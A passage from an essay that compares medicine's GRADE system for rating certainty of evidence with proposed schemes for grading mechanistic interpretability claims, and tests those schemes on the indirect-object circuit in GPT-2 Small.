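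These experts expected at least 86% of high-grade estimates to stay stable, but 71–76% did, depending on the definition of stable. They expected at most a third of the lowest-grade estimates to stay stable, but 54% did on the strictest definition. Given one estimate that stayed stable and one that didn't, using the grades to pick the stable one would work only 56–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

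The results are less damning than they look. Only 17 estimates had a high grade, and 12 or 13 of them stayed stable, which is compatible with a true stability rate of 86%. The researchers also drew their sample from topics on which Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews, eventually reached high certainty. Early evidence on such topics may be more stable than weak evidence usually is.

The survey also showed that even specialists overestimated the gap between "high" and the lowest grade. Patients and policymakers could interpret these labels differently from specialists. Reviewers can reduce the risk of misunderstanding by matching their wording to the grade. In another of Schünemann and colleagues' examples, a treatment with moderate-certainty evidence "probably decreases" diarrhoea in younger children, and one with low-certainty evidence "may decrease" it in older ones.

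*High certainty evidence is stable and trustworthy* (Djulbegovic, Koletsi and colleagues, 2024) compared 150 Cochrane reviews with later updates. This larger test produced more favorable results for the top grade.

| Original certainty | Reviews | Direction and statistical significance unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29 | 93% |
| Moderate | 45 | 75.6% |
| Low | 48 | 64.6% |
| Very low | 28 | 75.0% |

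High-certainty findings were clearly more stable than the rest. The three lower grades can't be told apart by stability, so GRADE worked like a two-level scale. The number of problems reviewers listed was more informative. Results stayed the same in 93.2% of reviews with no listed problem, 74.5% with one, 68.2% with two and 61.5% with three. A reader may therefore learn more from the reasons behind a grade than from the grade itself.

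An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *High quality (certainty) evidence changes less often than low‐quality evidence* (Djulbegovic, Ahmed and colleagues, 2022), reported that low and very low grades had about twice the odds of changing in an update. But estimates of the treatment's effect did not shift systematically with the grade, and the researchers concluded that methods of appraisal urgently need refining. That conclusion rests partly on 16 reviews whose grades fell, for which the average change in the odds ratio could have been anything from less than half to more than double.

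An estimate can also stay stable across updates and still be wrong. An update usually keeps the earlier trials and adds new ones, so the new estimate is partly based on the same data as the old one. If every trial shares the same bias, adding more of them won't remove it. Interpretability has the same problem when replications reuse the original method, as the dispute over cosets showed.

### What philosophers object to

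Jerkert asks what it means for one study design to rank above another. The strictest reading, that any randomised trial gives stronger evidence than any observational study, can't be right because some trials are terrible. A second reading is that a trial gives stronger evidence when all else is equal, but it rarely is between two such different kinds of study. The third is that trials typically give stronger evidence, and the fourth is that an ideal trial gives stronger evidence than an ideal observational study. Jerkert thinks the third reading fits GRADE best, since GRADE's adjustments can reverse the original order. None of these readings gives much guidance on how to combine a flawed trial with an observational study that has different flaws.

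The philosopher Christopher Blunt went further in a 2015 thesis on evidence hierarchies, arguing that the modest readings of these hierarchies are too weak to guide doctors, and that systems like GRADE leave out information doctors need, such as why some patients respond to a treatment and others don't. An average effect can hide these differences between patients. The same complaint applies to steering vectors that work on average but fail on many individual prompts.

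Mercuri, Baigrie and Upshur (2018), in *Going from evidence to recommendations*, criticise how evidence ratings are calculated. A failure to blind a trial and a high probability of reporting bias can each lower the rating by one level, but nobody has shown that they should reduce confidence equally. Mercuri and colleagues also point out that confidence depends on prior beliefs. A doctor who knows how a drug works may reasonably be convinced by one observational study, while another may reasonably doubt a single large trial of a treatment that makes no sense.

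In 2014, Brendan Clarke and colleagues argued that evidence of mechanisms, which the pyramid above puts last, should be considered alongside evidence from trials because the two serve different purposes. A trial can show that patients did better on average. Knowing how the treatment works helps rule out other explanations and judge which new patients will benefit. Perillat and Mercuri (2022), in *Clinical recommendations*, add that GRADE seems to need such knowledge anyway. For example, reviewers can hardly decide whether a trial in people with diabetes applies to other people without some idea of how the drug acts in the body.

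GRADE's developers have reasonable replies to much of this. Schünemann and colleagues accept that grading still involves judgement, but say that it operates "within a transparent structure". Reviewers have to give a reason for each level by which they lower a rating, so critics can dispute the reason. Guyatt and colleagues admit that review teams use different thresholds for calling a study biased, and doubt that anyone will ever know which is right. They ask teams to state their threshold.

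GRADE also does not always require randomisation. Guyatt and colleagues give a high certainty rating to a study of more than 97,000 people who had a colonoscopy, although the study had no comparison group. Bleeding or a perforated bowel within 30 days is so rare without the procedure that the colonoscopy almost certainly caused the cases that occurred. The example counters the criticism that GRADE is rigid, but it also supports Clarke and colleagues, because the high rating depends on background knowledge of what causes a perforated bowel.

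The reply to the charge of arbitrariness is weaker. Stating a threshold lets readers see it but doesn't justify it, and the stability results suggest that adding up levels doesn't separate moderate, low and very low evidence. The system has also become hard to use. *Why Core GRADE is needed* (Guyatt et al., 2025) acknowledges that 20 years of papers had left the guidance out of date and poorly organised.

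### Doubts that transfer to interpretability

All five of GRADE's reasons for lowering a rating have counterparts in interpretability.

| Reason | Counterpart |
|---|---|
| Risk of bias | Researchers choose the prompts and judge for themselves whether an explanation is satisfying |
| Inconsistency | Studies found anywhere from 30% to 94% of features shared between similar autoencoders |
| Indirectness | A lie detector that catches explicit admissions is offered as evidence about strategic deception |
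| Imprecision | Three successful audits out of three are compatible with a miss rate of 63% |
| Publication bias | Teams drop methods that failed without writing about them |

Imprecision needs the most care because it is easy to count the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues' 100,000 test sentences give a very precise average, but only for 15 templates and one model. The study resembles an n-of-1 trial with very many measurements, so it is strong evidence about GPT-2 Small on those templates but weak evidence about language models in general. Testing more sentences from the same templates would narrow the confidence interval without strengthening the evidence for the general claim.

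Indirectness may also deserve a heavier penalty in interpretability than in medicine. Doctors can often apply a result to new patients because human bodies work in broadly similar ways, but two language models with the same architecture may use different components for the same task.

Publication bias is harder to measure in interpretability than in medicine. Researchers could count the unpublished antidepressant trials because companies had registered them with a regulator, but nobody has to register an ablation experiment before running it.

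GRADE rates the certainty of evidence separately from the strength of a recommendation, and this separation carries over well to interpretability. A developer with low certainty about why a probe works might still use it as an extra alarm, if it takes few resources to run and false alarms do little harm. Using the same probe to justify removing another safeguard would require much more certainty, because a miss could then be disastrous.

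### Why randomisation transfers less well

Evidence from randomised trials starts with a high grade because randomisation makes the treated and untreated groups comparable. Researchers need two groups because they can't both give a patient a drug and withhold it at the same moment. This problem hardly exists inside a network, because an interpretability researcher can run the same prompt twice, once with a component ablated and once without, and keep everything else the same. The experiment may take seconds.

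If ablations started at high for that reason, nearly every causal claim in the field would start there. The starting grade would then do little to separate strong claims from weak ones, because the serious doubts are about how to interpret an intervention's result. The replacement value may have caused the damage, another component may have compensated, or a patch may have activated a path that the model never normally uses. These problems aren't confounding in the medical sense, and randomisation wouldn't remove them.

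Medicine's ranking of evidence fits interpretability better when experiments are expensive. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their largest models, so their evidence for those models was correlational and could be confounded, much like the link between coffee and cancer.

The reasons for raising a grade also carry over unevenly. In medicine, a large effect raises confidence because few confounders could produce it. But steering a network can produce a large effect by pushing activations into states they don't normally reach. Increasing the steering strength can also easily produce a dose-response curve, which is little evidence of how the model behaves without steering.

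The third reason, which Core GRADE dropped, may be the most useful. Self-repair tends to hide a component's importance, so a large effect from ablating the component is stronger evidence than it looks, provided the replacement value isn't causing the damage.

A trial can show that a drug works without showing how, so GRADE has no separate reason to lower a rating when a second mechanism fits the results equally well. For a completeness claim, such as having found "the circuit" for a behavior, a second mechanism is often the main doubt. In the network with two XOR circuits, a test of either circuit on all four inputs has no sampling error, repeats exactly and uses the same network the claim is about. None of GRADE's five reasons for lowering a rating clearly applies, so a claim to have found "the circuit for XOR" could keep a high grade even though it misses the other circuit.

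## Grading systems proposed for interpretability

Interpretability researchers have proposed several schemes, most of them in 2026. Some assign a grade, while others only list what authors should report or test. The schemes cover rival mechanisms, whereas GRADE has no criterion for lowering a rating when a second mechanism fits the results equally well.

A grade makes sense only for a claim that an experiment could refute. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) argues that interpretability can do more than ordinary evaluation because it may expose the internal failure behind a bad behaviour. But its claims must be testable to do this, and many current ones are not. The paper discusses an earlier critique by Leavitt and Morcos, who complained that researchers often use attention heatmaps and similar pictures to build intuition without stating a falsifiable hypothesis.

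### Five tiers and a ceiling

The most detailed scheme comes from Mechanistic Validity, a website on how to judge claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* sorts the evidence for such a claim by the question it answers:

- **Construct.** Does the claim name something well defined, and could it turn out to be false?
- **Measurement.** Are the measurements reliable, and do they beat a baseline?
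- **Internal.** Have interventions shown that the component is necessary, sufficient and specific?
- **External.** Does the result hold for other prompts, other strengths of intervention and other models?
- **Interpretive.** Does the explanation match the evidence, and have researchers excluded the alternatives?

Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts* turns the answers into five tiers. Each tier also requires everything in the tiers below it.

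| Tier | Main evidence required | An example from the site |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Proposed | A defined subject, a prediction that could fail and at least one measurement | A probe that reads singular or plural from layer 8 |
| 2. Causally suggestive | Removing the mechanism has a large effect, and a bigger one than removing a random set of the same size | The indirect-object circuit |
| 3. Mechanistically supported | The mechanism alone reproduces the behaviour, removing it mostly spares other behaviours, and the result is reliable and repeats | A circuit for comparing years |
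| 4. Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions find the same mechanism, and it holds for new prompts or another model size | Induction heads |
| 5. Validated (within scope) | Every component's function is known, a new quantitative prediction has come true, and tests show where the mechanism stops working | A small transformer that does clock arithmetic, where 9 + 5 = 2 |

A claim moves up only when it meets every condition for the next tier, so its weakest type of evidence limits how high it can go. Suppose four types of evidence would each allow tier 4, but the measurements are unreliable and allow only tier 1. Averaging would put the claim at 3.4, but this rule keeps it at tier 1. That seems right, because an unreliable instrument undermines every result that depends on it. The rule may still be too generous, because if a claim needs five independent things to be true and each is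 90% likely, the chance that all five are true is only 59%.

Because of the ceiling, a claim that failed a test of specificity can also end up in the same tier as one that nobody has tested for specificity. The full verdict is more informative than the tier name because it must include the strongest evidence, the weakest evidence, the main gap to fill and the scope of the claim.

The site also has two verdicts separate from the tiers. "Underdetermined", which has no equivalent in GRADE, means that several explanations fit the evidence about equally well. The site's example is a circuit that fills in argument names in the documentation of Python code. The circuit might track which variable belongs in which position, or it might just copy from a fixed distance back. Testing it on prompts where the two explanations predict different outputs would settle the question, but according to the site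 nobody has done this. A claim to have found "the circuit" in the network with two XOR circuits would also be underdetermined.

"Disconfirmed" means the evidence contradicts the claim. A prediction may have failed, or the effect may have come from the measurement procedure. The claim may also name something that isn't a coherent target. The site's example is "the bias circuit", which would fit this case if researchers can't separate it from the model's ordinary knowledge about gender.

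### An anonymous grader with inconsistent pages

Mechanistic Validity's home page lists no author, institution or accompanying paper, so readers can't tell whether one person or a team chose the grades, or whether the graders have a stake in the work they judge. The people behind it seem to do interpretability research, because its *Design Principles* page mentions the project's own experiments, in which two ways of finding a circuit picked almost entirely different components. One page of the taxonomy lists its last update as 16 May 2026.

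Readers can assess the site's criteria on their merits without knowing who wrote them. But the grades depend on the grader's judgement, and nobody has reported a second grader or an agreement score, so a tier from this site deserves about as much weight as the reasons given for it.

The site's pages also disagree about the order of the tiers. *Verdicts* ranks Triangulated above Mechanistically supported, while *The Five Validity Types* ranks it below and labels its tiers A, B, D, E and F, with no C. A reader told only that a claim is "Triangulated" therefore can't tell whether it has reached the third tier or the fourth.

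*The Five Validity Types* also states that no published paper has reached Validated. But Mechanistic Validity's *Case Studies* grades 13 claims and puts two in that tier: the clock-arithmetic network and a theory of how toy models store more features than they have dimensions. Three other claims have different grades on different pages. The year-comparison circuit and copy suppression are Mechanistically supported in *Verdicts* and only Causally suggestive in *Case Studies*. The Python circuit is Underdetermined in one and Causally suggestive in the other.

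The two top grades depend heavily on the words "within scope". Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of clock arithmetic reports that the claim satisfies every criterion, but names transfer to other architectures as its one weak point. Both statements can be true if the claim covers only the toy model studied. According to Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 5*, the claim would drop a tier if someone found a component it doesn't explain or refuted one of its quantitative predictions.

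### Rules for authors

Under other proposals, authors state their claims more precisely but don't grade the evidence. Joshi and colleagues offer a seven-item checklist. Authors write down exactly what they measured, which rung of Pearl's causal ladder their method reaches and which rung their claim needs. If the claim needs a higher rung than the method reaches, they must strengthen the experiment or weaken the wording. They then list the alternative explanations they haven't ruled out, what they varied to test robustness, and the models and tasks to which the claim applies.

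An author can fill in the checklist within an hour, but its rungs need to be defined more consistently. The checklist gives interchange interventions, which swap values between runs, as an example of counterfactual evidence. The codebook that the same researchers used for their audit puts a common form of these interventions one rung lower, so an author could pass the check using one document and fail it using the other.

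Lin and Liu borrow their rule from economics. An economist who claims that a training scheme raised wages is expected to say why the people who joined it are comparable with those who didn't. Readers can then argue about that assumption directly. Under the proposed rule, an interpretability paper would have to:

1. say in the abstract whether its claim is causal or only an association;
2. name the identification strategy, meaning the reasoning that leads from the experiment to this particular mechanism;
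3. list the assumptions in a numbered section, with the evidence for each;
4. stress each core assumption with a test, an analysis of what happens if it is false, or a statement of what finding would count against it;
5. explain how the conclusions change if an assumption fails.

The assumptions depend on the method. Someone who uses a sparse autoencoder to explain behaviour may be assuming that its dictionary matches the model's own features, that those features don't break down further and that none are missing. Someone who removes a concept and sees no effect is assuming the removal was complete. Lin and Liu want major conferences to add the rule to their submission checklists. The rule's weakness is its fourth requirement, which authors can meet by describing a possible refutation without looking for one.

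Hu and colleagues are more concerned with which experiment should come next. They take five principles from neuroscience, where researchers have faced the same problems for decades:

1. **Treat the object of study as a hypothesis.** A mechanism may not be organised in neurons, features or heads just because a method returned a good result there. In one study of the prefrontal cortex, task information was still readable from the remaining neurons after researchers had excluded the individually selective ones.
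2. **Separate represented information from used information.** Visual categories are decodable from much of the human visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.
3. **Separate causal relevance from causal role.** Suddenly silencing a certain region of a zebra finch's brain disrupts its song at once, but birds with permanent damage there recover. The sudden silencing also disturbs circuits further along, so its effect doesn't reveal what the region itself does.
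4. **Separate the roles of the parts from their organisation.** When researchers briefly silenced one side of a mouse's motor-planning area, its activity soon recovered. When they silenced both sides, it didn't recover in time. Each side can apparently restore the other.
5. **Look for what stays the same** across seeds, tasks and models, then ask again whether the original object of study was the right one.

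A further principle, that every result depends partly on how researchers measured it, underlies all five. Hu and colleagues don't expect one study to cover the whole list or follow its order. They also set no thresholds, so two readers could apply the principles to the same paper and disagree about how fully it satisfied them.

### Testing on new networks and reviewing after publication

In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes a procedure that a claim can clearly fail. Researchers first derive a prediction from the mechanism, register it, and test it on networks they haven't seen. They then intervene on the mechanism, with controls and a range of doses. Finally, they check that the claim still holds under new conditions without adjusting any settings.

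Bugaud tried this on small recurrent networks, which process a sequence one step at a time. The proposed mechanism involved dimensions of a network's internal state that don't vary with the input. On 300 new networks, the prediction had an AUROC of 0.97. At the threshold chosen in advance, 97.8% of its flags were correct, and it flagged 92% of the networks it should have. The mechanism broke in all 393 controlled interventions, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

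Thirteen of Bugaud's 15 hypotheses failed the thresholds Bugaud had registered. This may be the most reassuring number, because a procedure that accepted every hypothesis would be useless. The procedure suits claims about a population of networks, though, and training 300 new language models would take far more compute than training 300 small recurrent networks.

Earlier researchers had also built tests that a circuit can fail. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* applied three criteria to six published circuits: whether the circuit preserves the behaviour, whether the behaviour is confined to it, and whether it contains nothing unnecessary. Circuits that researchers had built into a model by hand fully met the criteria, while circuits discovered in trained models met them to varying degrees. The hand-built circuits are a useful check on the criteria, because a criterion that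 rejected them would be faulty.

Lan and colleagues want reviewing to continue after publication. They propose an online platform for results too small for a paper, such as a failed replication, an extra control or an objection to one graph. Readers could trace a claim back to the experiments and assumptions it depends on. If one of those turned out to be wrong, the platform would mark the claim as dubious and alert anyone following it. Guidelines would develop from discussions on the platform, and anyone could challenge them.

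Such small results already exist but are hard to find. Lan and colleagues cite a LessWrong comment in which a researcher retested the indirect-object circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method, and recovered only fractions of the original logit difference. Most people who cite the circuit's 87% score have probably never seen that comment.

Six of the seven researchers list an affiliation with the startup Martian, which could benefit from a market for audits. But the paper announces no product, and its arguments don't depend on who makes them. Nobody has tried the platform, which is a bigger reason for caution. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that it needs active users and has none yet.

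### Grading the indirect-object circuit

Wang and colleagues' circuit of 26 attention heads is a good test for these schemes because much is known about it. The first two rows of the table follow assessments by the schemes' creators. The other two come from applying the checklist and the principles to the experiments described earlier.

| Scheme | Result | What it asks for next |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic Validity | Causally suggestive, tier 2 of 5 | Effects on unrelated tasks, other ablation methods, error bars and a search for rival circuits |
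| Lin and Liu's disclosure rule | Not met | A list of three assumptions, tests of two of them, and what changes if they fail |
| Joshi and colleagues' checklist | Fails if the heads "perform" the task, passes if they "preserve 87% of the logit difference" | Weaker wording or stronger evidence |
| Hu and colleagues' principles | Use shown, several roles supported, organisation and stability partly open | Experiments on which rival accounts disagree |

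Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* passes the circuit on necessity and sufficiency, provided the reader accepts the ablation method. It also rates the account of detecting, suppressing and copying names as coherent. The main gap is specificity. The case study has a table of three circuits by four tasks, and only one of its 12 cells has a result. If removing the 26 heads also ruined the model's grammar or its recall of facts, they would be general-purpose components and a poor explanation of this task.

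The request for error bars is reasonable, but researchers should calculate them by resampling the 15 templates instead of the 100,000 sentences. That would show how much the score depends on which templates Wang and colleagues wrote.

The case study contains mistakes that a reader would catch only by checking the original experiments. Wang and colleagues got their 87% by keeping the 26 heads and replacing the other heads with averages, which tests sufficiency. The case study also gives 87% as the drop from removing the 26 heads, which would test necessity. The two numbers needn't be close, as the network with two XOR circuits showed. Mechanistic Validity's *Verdict Tier 2* gives a different figure for the removal, a drop of 0.73 with an absolute effect of 2.1 logits, and cites no source for it. If 0.73 means 73%, the drop from the original 3.56 would be 2.6 logits, not 2.1.

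The case study's figure of about 1.2 for the drop in logit difference after removing a single name mover is also hard to reconcile with self-repair. Wang and colleagues found that removing all three lowered the logit difference by 5%, or about 0.18. The 1.2 figure might cover only what the head sends directly to the output, but the case study doesn't include that qualification.

The case study also omits the strongest evidence against the circuit as a full explanation. Wang and colleagues' own completeness search found large gaps, and the circuit leaves out the MLPs. With this evidence included, the grade would probably stay at tier 2, but "is anything missing?" should be first in the list of gaps.

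Lin and Liu's rule handles this better, at least when it is followed through. They list three assumptions for the circuit: it contains every pathway for the task, patching doesn't switch on parallel pathways, and the logit difference captures the behaviour. The completeness search and the missing MLPs are evidence against the first, and the backup heads are a problem for the second. The third also needs a caveat, because the average probability of the right name was only 49%. Wang and colleagues would then have to claim a partial circuit under the fifth requirement.

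A completed checklist reaches a similar conclusion in fewer steps:

- **Measured:** the average logit difference with all heads outside the 26 set to their averages over three-name sentences.
- **Rungs:** the method is an intervention. "These heads perform the task" is counterfactual under the codebook, so the claim is too strong.
- **Alternatives not ruled out:** further backup heads, and a smaller circuit that scored better on faithfulness.
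- **Varied:** names and templates, and later, in Miller and colleagues' work, the ablation method.
- **Applies to:** GPT-2 Small on 15 templates, with the MLPs intact.

Under Hu and colleagues' principles, the name movers have the best-supported role, because separate tests showed that they copy names. The evidence that the model detects repetition is also good, but it can't show how these heads are organised. Hu and colleagues cite two 2024 studies that found fairly consistent algorithms across tasks and model sizes. Mechanistic Validity's case study lists checks across tasks and models as untested for this circuit, but those two studies may already provide some of the missing results.

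Under all four schemes, Wang and colleagues can claim that the heads matter to the task, but can't call them "the circuit" without qualification. The schemes differ most in what a better result would require. Wang and colleagues could satisfy the checklist by rewriting a few sentences, and most of the disclosure rule by adding a section, but they would need new experiments to move up a tier or settle how the heads work together. A paper that passes the checklist may therefore have exactly the same evidence as one that fails it.

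### Objections and replies

Lan and colleagues warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and they want any standard to be only one of several considerations. Their own demonstration shows the danger. They had a language model mark a short toy explanation of an indirect-object circuit against ten guidelines. The explanation passed eight, including robustness and comparison with null baselines, and failed only on trying several random seeds and on exploring ties when removing components. The language model checked whether the text provided evidence, without running anything. Bai and colleagues' automated evaluator agreed with experts far less often when it couldn't use the code.

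*Design Principles* claims that Mechanistic Validity can't be gamed, because more evidence of one type never makes up for a lack of another. The rule prevents that substitution, but researchers can still choose an easy test for each criterion or narrow the scope until the claim passes. Completed entries can also look better supported than they are. For example, a table in the case study gives the overlap in the circuit's membership under different methods as roughly 0.61, marked only as an estimate, although the case study also reports that nobody has published a systematic comparison. These problems seem to support Hill's refusal to turn his viewpoints into a checklist.

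Lan and colleagues respond to researchers who think the field is too young for standards by arguing that guidelines can start as drafts and change with use, and that nobody should trust an audit system before people have tested and refined it. They also argue that general methods such as patching and steering will outlast individual tools. The methods probably will last, but the objects researchers study with them are less likely to. Google DeepMind went from favouring sparse autoencoders to giving them low priority within about a year, and researchers are now reconsidering single neurons. A standard that required autoencoder features would already look dated, but Hu and colleagues' first principle would still apply.

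I think the objection is strong against fixed thresholds, but not against asking authors to disclose their assumptions. For example, a claim may need a selectivity index above 10 to leave tier 2, which presumably means that the target behaviour degrades more than ten times as much as others. The page gives no reason for choosing 10. Disclosure requires no such number, and a bad list of assumptions does little damage.

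Disclosure can also fail by becoming boilerplate. Lin and Liu accept this and suggest that reviewers learn to tell real assumptions from perfunctory ones. Their rule applies only to papers that use causal vocabulary, so authors could avoid it by describing their results as associations. Many readers would still interpret those results causally, as the medical studies of the word "association" found.

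Disagreement between raters is a problem for every scheme that needs judgement. Human coders agreed only weakly about which papers disclosed their assumptions, and language models agreed less about the strength of claims than about methods. Mechanistic Validity even gives three of its 13 claims different grades on different pages. Printing the reasons for a grade partly helps, because two readers who disagree about whether the indirect-object circuit belongs in tier 2 or tier 3 can still agree that nobody has measured its effect on grammar.

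The last objection is that a useful method doesn't need a certified explanation. Lan and colleagues answer that someone still has to define "useful". A steering method may work well on a benchmark that doesn't resemble real use. Joshi and colleagues suggest that different uses need different amounts of certainty about the internals. A yes-or-no detector only needs to recover the concept in any form that keeps the two classes linearly separable. Steering requires finding the right subspace, and editing a piece of knowledge requires finding the individual element.

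Usefulness can therefore justify asking for a lower grade in some cases, but not for no grade at all. A single ladder of grades also suits some research goals better than others. *The Endgame for Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that Nanda's pragmatic approach and Gao's ambitious one remain in conflict because the field has no agreed end goal. Mechanistic Validity puts a complete explanation at the top, which suits Gao's goal. A pragmatic team could have a thoroughly tested detector that never leaves tier 1, because detection requires no intervention.

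### Have later replications confirmed the grades?

There is no published evidence that claims with better grades under any of these schemes hold up more often. Mechanistic Validity's tiers can't be tested on the replications that helped to set them. For example, the indirect-object circuit got its grade partly because of Miller and colleagues' later work. A fair test would grade each claim from the original paper alone, fix the grade, and then check whether the claim held up in later work.

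Such a test could go wrong, for example on the small networks that combine reorderings. In early 2023, Chughtai and colleagues' matrix explanation had several kinds of supporting evidence and no published rival. A grader could easily have rated the claim near the top, and would then have had to lower the rating after the next two papers.

Joshi and colleagues collected replication data but did not report comparing it with their gap scores. Lin and Liu describe cases where later work exposed an unstated assumption, but they chose those cases because something had gone wrong. To show that disclosure predicts success, they would also need papers whose unstated assumptions turned out to be true. Hu and colleagues have no grades to test, and Lan and colleagues have no platform yet.

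Bugaud comes closest, because every claim has to succeed on fresh networks before it passes. All 393 interventions succeeded, so the true failure rate for the mechanism tested is probably below 0.8% in those networks. But this was one researcher's test of one mechanism, so it doesn't show how often claims that pass the procedure hold up when somebody else tests them.

If 90% of highly graded claims held up and 60% of the others did, a comparison would need about 32 claims in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Mechanistic Validity has graded only 13 claims in total, seven of them Causally suggestive and none Mechanistically supported. The graders would also have to be unaware of the replication results, which rules out most experts on famous circuits and any language model trained on the later papers.
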